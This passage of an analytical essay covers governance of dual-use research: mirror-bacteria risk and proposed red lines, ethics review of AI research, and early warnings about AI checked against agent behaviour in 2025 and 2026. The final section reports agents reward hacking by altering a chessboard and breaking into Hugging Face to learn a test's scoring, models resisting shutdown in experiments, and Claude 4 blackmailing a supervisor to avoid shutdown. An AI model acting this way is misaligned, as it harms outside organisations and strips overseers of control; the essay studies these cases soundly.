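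The sugars on a cell's surface, called glycans, add to the uncertainty. They vary more in handedness than proteins do, and the immune system can recognize both forms. Zhu points out that a whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins alone. Nobody knows whether macrophages, the immune cells that engulf and digest microbes, could do the same to a mirror bacterium.

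David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the *Science* article exaggerated the danger and said too little about what the immune system can do and which drugs doctors could use. He found the 299-page technical report published with it more reasoned. Early computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work. Adamala and colleagues accept that new medicines or resistant crops might offer some protection, but see no way to deploy them across the world's ecosystems.

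By the strict test of foreseeability, the warning about mirror bacteria explains a mechanism for harm but does not give a reliable probability. Opinions about the risk differ widely. Ellington places mirror organisms at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, while Esvelt thinks the main uncertainty is which mirror bacterium would be worst. Physicists worried about colliders could point out that cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions many times. Biologists have no such record for mirror bacteria, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse a cell's whole chemistry at once. Zhu speculates that mirror organisms may have existed in nature all along. Nobody has found one, but finding one would be strong evidence that the rest of life can survive at least some of them.

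### The case against stopping early

Zhu mainly argues that critics should distinguish mirror molecules from mirror organisms. Dozens of mirror molecules are in development as drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly and tends to react to them only mildly. A living cell is far more complex than anything chemists can now make. Zhu's group needed nearly four years to make a single mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. He compares halting the research now to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He argues that if such a distant danger justified a moratorium on basic research, so would many dangers in chemistry, physics and computer science.

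The comparison with electricity is weak because a city could switch off a dangerous current but could not remove a bacterium that had spread through the soil. The argument about other fields is stronger, but Steel's version of the precautionary principle offers an answer to it, because few fields have produced a plausible mechanism for irreversible harm on this scale.

Much of Zhu's article defends research that nobody has proposed to stop. Adamala and colleagues asked for no new restrictions on making mirror proteins or RNA for science and medicine, and Zhu thinks a ban on creating mirror organisms that could endanger health or the environment should be uncontroversial. They disagree about research that goes further than making a mirror drug but stops short of making a mirror cell.

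The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of the September 2025 workshop, records a similar range of views without trying to reach a consensus. Two speakers saw significant benefits and few risks in mirror molecules. Another said significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another said natural barriers might limit progress toward a self-replicating mirror organism.

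People who say it is too early mean different things. Ellington thinks so much is unknown that assessing the risk is very difficult, although he wants the discussion to continue. Romy Chakraborty, a workshop participant, made the narrower claim that it was premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, says in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* that "we should not restrict research too early". Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, asks in Ireland's article, "But what are the signs it's too early?" All these positions are weak on this point, because unless someone says which result would make it time to act, people can keep calling restrictions premature until a laboratory has the organism.

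### Where to draw the line

Adamala and colleagues want nobody to create a mirror organism, even a deliberately weakened one, because another laboratory could remove its safeguards. They also want nobody to produce a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They would reconsider only if compelling evidence showed that mirror life posed no extraordinary danger. This puts the burden of proof on those who say the technology is safe, whereas DuPont in 1975 put it on those who said CFCs were harmful. Like DuPont, the scientists have not said what evidence would be enough.

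Alta Charo, a law professor who helped write recommendations on human gene editing, told the workshop that a moratorium with no criteria for a decision is a veiled call for prohibition. Prohibition may be acceptable for the mirror organism itself. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways, so the foreseeable loss from giving it up is small. Having little to lose is one of Gardiner's conditions for taking the most cautious option. That condition is harder to satisfy for earlier steps, which have benefits of their own.

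Evans and colleagues agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria, but they think the *Science* article says too little about the steps before that. Readers could take it to permit everything up to the last easy step, or to forbid any research that could someday help create them. Evans and colleagues propose barriers along the way, where research would stop while scientists and the public decided whether to go further. A good barrier makes it obvious when someone has crossed it and marks a difference that people care about. For about fifty years, for example, scientists have been unable to casually cross the line between editing a patient's cells and editing genes that children inherit. A rule that allows gene editing only for "serious" diseases is weaker, because people disagree about which diseases are serious.

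They suggest five possible barriers. The earliest would delay useful work on ordinary cells, while the last would allow mirror bacteria that could live only under tightly controlled conditions. They warn against an even later barrier that would let someone make a fully capable mirror bacterium but not release it, because a rogue or careless person could easily release one. They suggest that, for now, making a mirror ribosome could be the forbidden step. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and no cell can live without them.

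This suggestion has support from people who disagree about the danger. Adamala sees the ribosome as a natural place to draw the line, and Ellington told the workshop that it might be a red line. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but he could accept its use in manufacturing if nobody put it into a cell. Zhu's laboratory has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016 and is still years away. He believes that it would greatly speed up drug discovery, so a ban would be a real loss, much of it to his group.

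Zhu prefers a later checkpoint, the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He argues that there would still be time to write rules after that, and that scientists would know more by then. His checkpoint would work only if an ordinary cell comes first, its makers announce it, and governments act before anyone makes a mirror version. Governments may not act that quickly, since the first American guidelines on recombinant DNA came three years after Boyer's talk.

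In the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (July 2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues reject this approach of updating rules as research advances. They think there are few reliable early warning signs, and containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They would start now on measures that take a long time, such as laws and treaties, and work with China in particular. They also want the United States to commit to never making mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying.

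That last recommendation would have been hard to accept in 1940, when American physicists feared that Hitler would be the only one with an atomic bomb. But a bomb gives its owner power over others, whereas a mirror bacterium that worked as feared would also kill its maker's people and crops, so a country would gain nothing by making it first. RAND's plan depends on the scientists' assessment of the danger, which Kalra and colleagues treat as sufficient reason to prepare. If that assessment is exaggerated, broad restrictions on biology could be very wasteful, unlike transparency and shared research.

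Existing measures are patchy. Several American funders have said they will not fund research aimed at creating mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but nobody can enforce it. Under a footnote in the American policy, creating mirror organisms is one of the outcomes that can disqualify a project from federal money. A mirror ribosome is not an organism, so reviewers would have to judge whether a project to make one could lead to the creation of a mirror organism.

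### Studying a hazard without creating it

The most direct way to test whether an animal could fight off a mirror bacterium would be to infect the animal with one, but that would require creating the bacterium. Work on parts of the organism raises a milder form of this problem, because making larger and more complex mirror molecules to test the danger may also make the organism easier to build.

Adamala and colleagues would sort studies by what they produce. Researchers could test how the immune system responds to individual mirror molecules and develop ways to detect mirror bacteria, but they should not make the bacteria or any key precursor. The work should be open and international, so that nobody mistakes it for a weapons program. At the workshop, Imperiale, who served on the advisory board that reviewed the bird flu papers, suggested also asking whether a less risky experiment could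 answer the same question. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether human immune cells respond to a mirror protein can add just that protein to cells in a dish.

Fady's center has drawn up a list of low-risk experiments of this sort, with grants to support them. He thinks the next step is to check whether the immune system really would fail to detect mirror bacteria, and that this should not be hard with a laboratory and funding. Workshop participants suggested agreeing on a set of mirror components and testing them in animals or in organoids (small lab-grown tissues).

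Such experiments test whether particular defenses work against particular molecules, so they cannot show how all the defenses would perform together against a growing population of bacteria. Reviewers raised a similar difficulty with *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, which combined tests of antibiotics with tests of how the immune system recognizes peptides. One reviewer wrote that parts of the paper's discussion relied on hypothetical scenarios instead of robust experimental evidence, and that it did too little to connect the two lines of work.

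The results could also create risks. Reassuring findings about a few molecules might encourage someone to build the organism before the larger question is answered, and alarming ones could show a would-be attacker which defenses fail. Research on countermeasures carries a similar risk. Zhu hopes that mirror enzymes could someday detect and destroy mirror organisms in the environment, but making them also gives chemists practice in building large mirror molecules. Kalra and colleagues would therefore keep countermeasures as a limited fallback.

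Someone still has to apply these distinctions to real proposals, but RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* reports that there is no established mechanism for deciding which research to restrict and which to monitor. For most mirror research, researchers and their funders therefore still make that decision, as they did in 2019.

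## AI research papers: ethics review at funding and at publication

The American dual-use policy of July 2026 covers only the life sciences, and it exempts most biological research done entirely on a computer. It does not cover researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), few of whom have to convince anyone else that their results will not do harm. Their universities have ethics boards, but these were not set up to assess that risk.

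### What ethics boards leave out

American universities have institutional review boards to protect the people whom researchers study. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, trace these boards to the Belmont Report of 1979, which responded to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. In that experiment, government doctors left hundreds of Black men untreated for decades.

Institutional review boards apply a federal regulation called the Common Rule, which has them weigh the risks to research subjects against the expected benefits. According to HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within its responsibility. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example, which suggests a good reason for the restriction. A board that could weigh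 such effects might block a study because its members disliked its likely findings.

Suppose a team writes a program that picks out faces in a crowd, using photographs that are already public. A board may decline to review the project because its subject is an algorithm and not a person. If the team recruits twenty volunteers to test the program, the board will ask whether they have consented and who can see their pictures, but not what a secret police force could do with the program.

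Asking the boards to consider this wider question would not be a simple fix. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies in which boards' decisions varied greatly, even though they were judging harm to volunteers, which is much easier to define than harm to society.

European law leaves a similar gap. Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 and reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. Most of the act's requirements also don't apply to a product until a company puts it on the market or into service, although separate rules cover tests in real-world conditions. The legislators wanted to protect the freedom of science and expected researchers to follow recognized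 ethical standards, so oversight again depends on the ethics boards.

AI researchers have instead experimented with reviewing their work when they release a program, publish a paper or apply for money.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI had trained it on about eight million web pages, and it could continue almost any opening in plausible English. OpenAI described the model in a paper and released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to impersonate others online or to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse.

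OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, OpenAI and several universities studied how the model might be misused and how well people and software could recognize text it generated. Some researchers complained that they could not check claims about a model they did not have, and others suspected a publicity stunt.

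OpenAI correctly described how people would misuse programs like GPT-2, but it overestimated GPT-2 itself. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Its caution cannot be the reason, because in August two young computer scientists from Brown University had released their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 worth of computing, and no flood of fake news followed. Later models wrote far more convincing text, and people did use them for spam, fraud and propaganda. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its models, though none seemed to have gained a much larger audience that way.

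OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 did little harm, since everyone had the model within nine months. But withholding a model works only until someone else can build it, and in this case others could after six months. No outsider could have overruled OpenAI, so the delay was not oversight. In 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-3, a much larger successor, on its own computers and gave customers remote access, so that it could cut off anyone who abused it.

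### The impact statements of 2020

The paper on GPT-3 appeared at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI. That year the organizers for the first time required every author to discuss the possible good and bad consequences of the research for society. The statement did not count toward the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply.

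*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings. The longest statement, from the GPT-3 paper, was 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. The shortest was "Not applicable". The average was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and roughly 10% of papers effectively opted out.

Authors tended to say more about benefits than about harms. Statements contained an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", though Ashurst and colleagues call this measure crude. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021), a closer reading of 300 statements, also suggests this tendency. Some authors listed only benefits, and others declared that there were no harms. One wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage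 from this research". Among effects on society, authors most often mentioned bias (24% of statements) and privacy (19%), while 6% of statements mentioned effects on jobs. None of the paper's categories of impact was large-scale catastrophe.

Authors had little reason to put more effort into their statements. The official guidance was thin, and the organizers had said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. Admitting a serious risk could also embarrass an employer, and about a third of the papers had both academic and company affiliations. In a small survey of researchers, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statements, and just under half had spent less than one.

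The conference also had a stronger safeguard, because reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns and the conference could reject it. Prunkl and colleagues report that the organizers sent 13 flagged papers with good technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed a problematic data set. These 13 papers were a small fraction of the more than 11,000 submissions the conference had received.

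The separate statement lasted one year. The organizers of the 2021 conference surveyed authors, consulted others in the field, and concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They replaced the statement with a checklist that includes a question about whether authors have discussed any potential negative effects on society. Ashurst and colleagues think hostility to the requirement may have contributed to the change, and that one year was too short to judge what statements could achieve. The checklist is better in one way, because the question is specifically about harms and authors can't answer it with a list of benefits. But any discussion of harm now counts toward the page limit. The organizers added a page for this discussion, but authors may use it for something else.

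Both versions came at the end of the research, when reviewers can do little about what the authors have already done. In 2015, for example, researchers submitted a paper to a networking conference after measuring internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent. After a long debate, the program committee published it with a statement at the front about the ethical controversy, but the people whose browsers had requested the censored sites had already been exposed to any risk.

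### What authors change after an ethics flag

A late objection might still improve an author's next version. The newest evidence comes from *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), which studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Reviewers flagged 2,498 of 47,893 submissions for ethics concerns, and the annual number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

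Nishi and colleagues searched for later public versions of those papers, checked each likely match by hand, and kept 446. For each one they found the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the old and new versions. They did not count a revised discussion of harms as a change to the research.

| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 48.7% |
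| Mainly the wording, such as claims or stated limitations | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or evaluations | 5 | 1.1% |

83% of the papers reappeared with the disputed methods and procedures unchanged. In the other 17%, authors had made changes such as adding safety evaluations, seeking approval from an ethics board, or removing details that identified people.

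To learn why, the team read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version, which went to different reviewers. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so the next group might never mention it. The team also interviewed three of the 25 researchers it invited. One compared peer review to a "coin flip" and had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

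The 83% is not a failure rate, because some reviewers were probably mistaken and in six of the 25 histories the authors were already following the practice in question. The 17% may overstate reviewers' influence, because authors also change their methods for other reasons and the study has no comparison group of papers without flags. The largest uncertainty is about the papers that never reappeared. The team found successors for only about a quarter of the rejected and withdrawn papers. Some authors may have given up a project because of the flag, which would be the greatest effect of ethics review, but this method could not detect it.

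Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially disclose any ethics concerns that earlier reviewers flagged, so that those concerns are not lost when the reviewers change. They also suggest that conferences require a short ethics submission early, while authors can still change the data and experiments.

### Stanford's condition for funding

Applicants for research funding have not yet run their experiments, but simply asking them about risks achieves little. When a British research council required nanoscience applicants to list the possible environmental, health and social effects of their work, very few discussed the environment and none discussed future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. Some later said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other fields.

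Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review supplies such specialists and makes the money depend on the result. It works with an institute at the university that awards grants for AI research:

1. Applicants attach a statement, usually of a page or more, on the risks of the project to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also explain how the design of the project will reduce these risks.
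2. The institute judges scientific merit and passes on the proposals that it would like to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The members come from departments such as computer science, history, medicine and philosophy.
4. The panel clears proposals that cause little concern and asks the other applicants to respond, sometimes more than once.
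5. The panel makes its recommendation, and the institute releases the money. The institute keeps the final decision, but it pays nobody until the review is complete.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. Panelists raised issues that the applicants had missed in 26 of the 35 small projects. They also pressed applicants who had named a risk without saying how they would reduce it. One team was working on noninvasive ways to sense stress at work. It knew that oppressive employers or governments might use them for surveillance, but had promised only to take privacy and users' control seriously. After discussions with the panel, the team promised to explain the privacy features of its design, and why they mattered, in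 every paper from the project.

The panel was more lenient with a project on interpreting satellite-style images of the earth. The researchers argued that authoritarian states already had the means to build such models for surveillance, and promised to stick to environmental uses. The panelists replied that naming the possibility of malicious use did not prevent it, but they cleared the project without asking for a response. They could probably have done little else short of opposing it, because the researchers' promise would not bind later users.

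Bernstein and colleagues, who designed and ran the review, then surveyed the researchers behind the 35 small projects and received answers from 23. Of those who answered, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research. Among those whom the panel had asked to respond, 67% said so. Everyone who answered was willing to go through the review again.

These are opinions, and people who have just received a grant may speak kindly of the process that led to it. Nobody recorded what the researchers planned or believed beforehand, and a few had applied to the program because it included the review. If the process influenced none of the twelve projects whose researchers did not answer, the share falls to a little under 40%. Interviews with 16 of the researchers give a better idea of what "influenced" meant. Four named a specific change, and two of the four had made significant changes,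 including an engineer who was reconsidering the project's main question to put privacy first. Six more expected the review to shape work that had barely begun. Another said the panel's advice might have changed the project if the team had not already collected its data, so even review at the funding stage can come too late.

The Stanford figure cannot be compared with the 17% from ICLR, since one counts researchers who reported an influence and the other counts papers that visibly changed. But changing a plan is easier than repeating an experiment, so early review plausibly has more effect than review at publication. Stanford's review also reached every applicant, including those who would never have volunteered for it.

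The panel was weakest at assessing probability. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organizers began to require a plan for reducing each risk instead. That stopped applicants from explaining their risks away, but it also left out probability, which is half of the strict test of foreseeability. A medical researcher complained that the review had not helped with the hard part, judging how serious each concern was and whether the benefits outweighed it.

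### Methods with no single use

In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* (Brenneis, 2025), the philosopher Andreas Brenneis argues for such review across AI research. He thinks safeguards have to begin early in the research because AI is so difficult to govern. He recommends that researchers assess the risk of misuse at the outset, use checklists, and preregister their studies by putting their plans on record before they start. Research ethics committees would evaluate the possible misuse of the results, with medical ethics committees as a model. The Common Rule excludes this task from the work of American boards. Germany has committees for the ethics of security-relevant research, and Heinrichs, Ergin Aslan and colleagues (2025), including Brenneis, have written a *Guideline on dual use and misuse of research* to help them.

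The main objection is that much AI research produces general methods. Prunkl and colleagues point out that a single machine learning technique may have many applications, and that even social scientists who specialize in the subject struggle to predict the effects of those applications. Suppose a mathematician discovers how to train a model with 5% less computing. A hospital could use her method to read scans, and a government to track dissidents. She can imagine both uses, but neither she nor a committee can say how much her paper will add to either, so on the strict test she has foreseen nothing. Some NeurIPS authors made the same point in 2020, and one group called the ethical effects of applying its work an "indirect (and unpredictable) side-effect".

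The objection holds for her paper but not for the whole field. At NeurIPS, about a quarter of papers on theory and on optimization opted out of the impact statement, compared with 2% of papers on applications. Most AI researchers could therefore say something about how people might use their work, and a funder could reserve close review for projects with a recognizable use. Generality is also less of an excuse once somebody has trained a model. GPT-3 had no single purpose either, but its makers could try it and see what it did, so they wrote at length about how people might abuse it.

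Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, argues that a researcher's intent is too narrow a test, since harm can arise as research circulates and other people put it to new purposes. The mathematician's method could lead to harm in this way, but that possibility gives a reviewer no reason to stop her, and a compulsory statement from her would probably resemble the seven sentences of 2020. The more serious worry is that such improvements accumulate. Fifty like hers would together cut the cost of training a model by more than 90%, which might put a dangerous one within reach of many more people, and no reviewer of any one paper would have had grounds to object. For research of this kind, it makes more sense to review the large training runs in which companies combine such methods, because reviewers can at least test what the resulting model can do.

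## Frontier AI: early warnings, and oversight before release

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, and training one combines many separate methods. The developer first adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts text well. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, software scores the model's attempts at tasks and strengthens whatever led to high scores. The developer can then run the model as an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by writing and running code. Mathematicians and computer scientists warned about such machines long before anyone could build one. Several of their warnings can now be checked against what agents did in 2025 and 2026.

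### Five warnings, 1951 to 2016

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computing, gave a lecture in 1951 called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He argued that once machines could think, they would probably soon outstrip people. The machines would not die, and they could improve by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing did not explain how they would take control or how likely this was.

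Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, came closer to explaining how such harm could happen. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from checkers programs that learned to beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener saw two dangers in such machines. One was their speed. People can in principle understand anything a machine does, but perhaps only long after it has finished, so an operator may not know to switch it off in time. He compared the operator to a patient whose muscles work perfectly but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

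The other danger was that a machine might pursue exactly the goal it had been given. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody wanted. A machine that had learned from war games could win "on points" in a way that destroyed the nation, if the scoring rules did not match what the country wanted.

In 1965 another British mathematician, Irving John Good, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good favored building such a machine early, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on it.

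In *The Basic AI Drives*, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave a step-by-step argument for how people could lose control of an AI system. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so preventing that serves its goal. More computers and energy would also help, so it would break into other machines, copy itself and take resources. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and wrote in the abstract that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk on the paper, he added that such a system would treat any barrier its designers put around it as another problem to solve.

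In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) left out superintelligence because they thought extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation. They used the example of an office cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own camera. This is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. If the designers reward it only for moving a box, it may knock over a vase on the way, and they can't list in advance everything it should avoid damaging. Amodei and colleagues expected these accidents to matter more as developers used more reinforcement learning, put systems into more complicated settings, and let them act directly instead of only making recommendations.

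### What agents did in 2025 and 2026

Small cases of reward hacking came first. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers had AI agents play chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The agents occasionally altered the board in their own favor, most often when the researchers had told them that they could not win by normal play. The paper is skeptical of such research and compares it to the work of scientists in the 1970s who believed they had taught apes language, but who relied too much on anecdotes and read human traits into the animals. That warning is fair for claims about what a model intends, but the agents did alter the board, whatever their intentions.

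The July 2026 incident was far more serious. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, and between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, and secondarily to steal the answers.

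Other companies' models had done similar things. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. The first break-in was in April. In September The Next Web reported on simulations run by the British government's AI Security Institute. With OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

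These events confirm the warning about reward hacking, on a larger scale than in the cleaning robot example. They also support Wiener's point about speed. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but it did not know that it needed to.

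Omohundro's prediction that machines would break into other machines is harder to judge. The agents did so, but he expected it of systems that were gathering resources and copying themselves. His chess robot is also a poor guide to actual chess programs. Stockfish plays better than any human but does nothing to stop anyone from closing it, because it can only choose moves. Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that can act on the world and represent the effects of their actions. Agents built on language models can do both to some degree.

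### Whether models resist being switched off

Omohundro's best-known prediction has had the most direct test. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which he considers the most comprehensive so far. The researchers gave 13 leading models a series of math problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, each model received a message that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

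The researchers had told the models to finish a task and had given them no reason to think that shutting down mattered more. When an instruction told the models to accept shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. A team at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to shut themselves down. The models also stopped resisting when the instructions gave a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a better system would replace them.

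In an earlier test, Anthropic gave Claude 4 fictional emails that implied a supervisor was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown.

A short calculation shows why theorists expect resistance. Suppose an agent assigns the value U to continuing and P to being shut down. Somebody will press the off button with probability g if the agent does nothing, and with a lower probability f if it interferes. The agent can then expect

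- gP + (1 − g)U if it leaves the button alone;
- fP + (1 − f)U if it interferes.

The agent gains (g − f)(U − P) by interfering with the button, which is positive whenever U is greater than P. If U is 10, P is 0, g is 50% and f is 10%, the agent expects 5 from leaving the button alone and 9 from interfering. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version of this result for agents whose preferences satisfy six conditions. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

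Thorstad accepts the proof but doubts that it describes the agents people will build. His dog would rather eat rubbish in the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent could prefer to carry on with its work unless someone asks it to stop. He also points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, so survival may serve one of them without being the best choice overall. And an argument that such agents will cause human extinction has to show that an agent would resist shutdown even when its actions were leading to catastrophe, although the catastrophe would defeat many of the goals an agent might have.

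The experiments partly support both sides. Most of the models behaved like the dog once the instruction was clear, which is good evidence that developers can train in the preference Thorstad describes. But three models lacked this preference by default, and one of them showed it only when the instruction was unusually strongly worded. Nobody could have been harmed in the math experiment, so the result cannot show how a model would behave when the stakes were high. Thorstad wrote in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face became public. That attack harmed an outsider, but it did not test whether agents accept being shut down.

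The evidence on Good's prediction is also incomplete. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. AI now helps to design AI, but the runaway improvement Good foresaw would require each generation to speed up the next with little human help.

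| Prediction | What happened in 2025 and 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turing: machines outstrip people and take control | Agents coordinated without permission, but people remain in control | Untested |
| Wiener: operators understand a fast machine too late to stop it | OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack | Borne out |
| Wiener, Amodei and colleagues: machines satisfy the score and defeat its purpose | Agents altered a chessboard and broke into a company to learn about a test's scoring | Borne out |
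| Good: machines design better machines | AI does a growing part of AI research under supervision | Partly borne out |
| Good: an intelligence explosion follows | No such explosion | Untested |
| Omohundro: machines resist being turned off | Some models did in experiments, mostly until instructions were clear | Partly borne out |
| Omohundro: machines break into others to copy themselves and take resources | Agents broke in, but apparently for information | Partly borne out |
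| Loss of control leads to human extinction | Nothing comparable | Untested |

The success of the modest predictions gives some support to the extreme ones, because they share a mechanism. But we can't infer from it how likely extinction is, since extinction would also require AI agents to overcome every human attempt to stop them. People who expect extinction often cite Szilard. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells how Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%, and how a colleague answered that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. But physicists in 1939 knew that counting neutrons would settle the question, and nobody has proposed an equally decisive measurement for AI.

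### Forecasts that failed

People who think about dangerous machines have been bad at predicting when they will arrive. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* collection, but nobody did. Wiener was more careful. He reported that friends of his expected a machine to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but made no prediction himself because he was no expert on chess. The program Belle reached that level in 1983, about 24 years later.

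Predictions about society have been less accurate. In the Knight Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar gives several examples. Some writers expected machine-written text to destroy democratic institutions. Earlier, others expected recommendation software to trap people in echo chambers, or targeted advertising to control them. The effects turned out to be more complicated, and research has found that targeted advertising has modest effects at most. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, also writing for the Knight Institute, examined 78 deepfakes (fabricated images and recordings) from election campaigns and concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem.

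These forecasts all made the mistake of assuming that because a technology could do something, it would, however people and institutions responded. Critics of anticipatory AI ethics, the attempt to find a technology's ethical problems before they arise, call this technological determinism. They also object on moral grounds that people who warn of immensely powerful AI repeat the claims of the companies selling it, and that attention to imagined disasters may distract from the people existing systems harm. They add that a writer who considers only the worst outcome has no advice for the more likely case that it doesn't happen.

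Lazar defends a more limited kind of anticipation. He asks which hazards would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems entered society roughly as it is, without forecasting how everything will turn out. His best example is discrimination by software that helps make decisions about people. The harm has so far been smaller than readers of the research might have feared, and he gives the researchers some of the credit, because they demonstrated the bias early, proposed remedies and argued against using the worst systems. If he is right, precautions reduced the danger, and it would be a mistake to count it as a false alarm.

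The paper by Amodei and colleagues is this sort of work. It describes hazards in methods that already existed, which required no predictions about elections or labor markets. Turing's warning is a forecast of the whole outcome, and so are the arguments that superintelligent AI will kill everyone whatever the world is like when it arrives. Lazar thinks even radically transformative AI is close enough to study, because the companies now at the frontier will probably build it and its design will probably resemble today's. He admits that reasonable experts disagree. His method also becomes less reliable as the technology becomes more powerful, because it assumes a stable society and transformative AI would, by definition, change society quickly.

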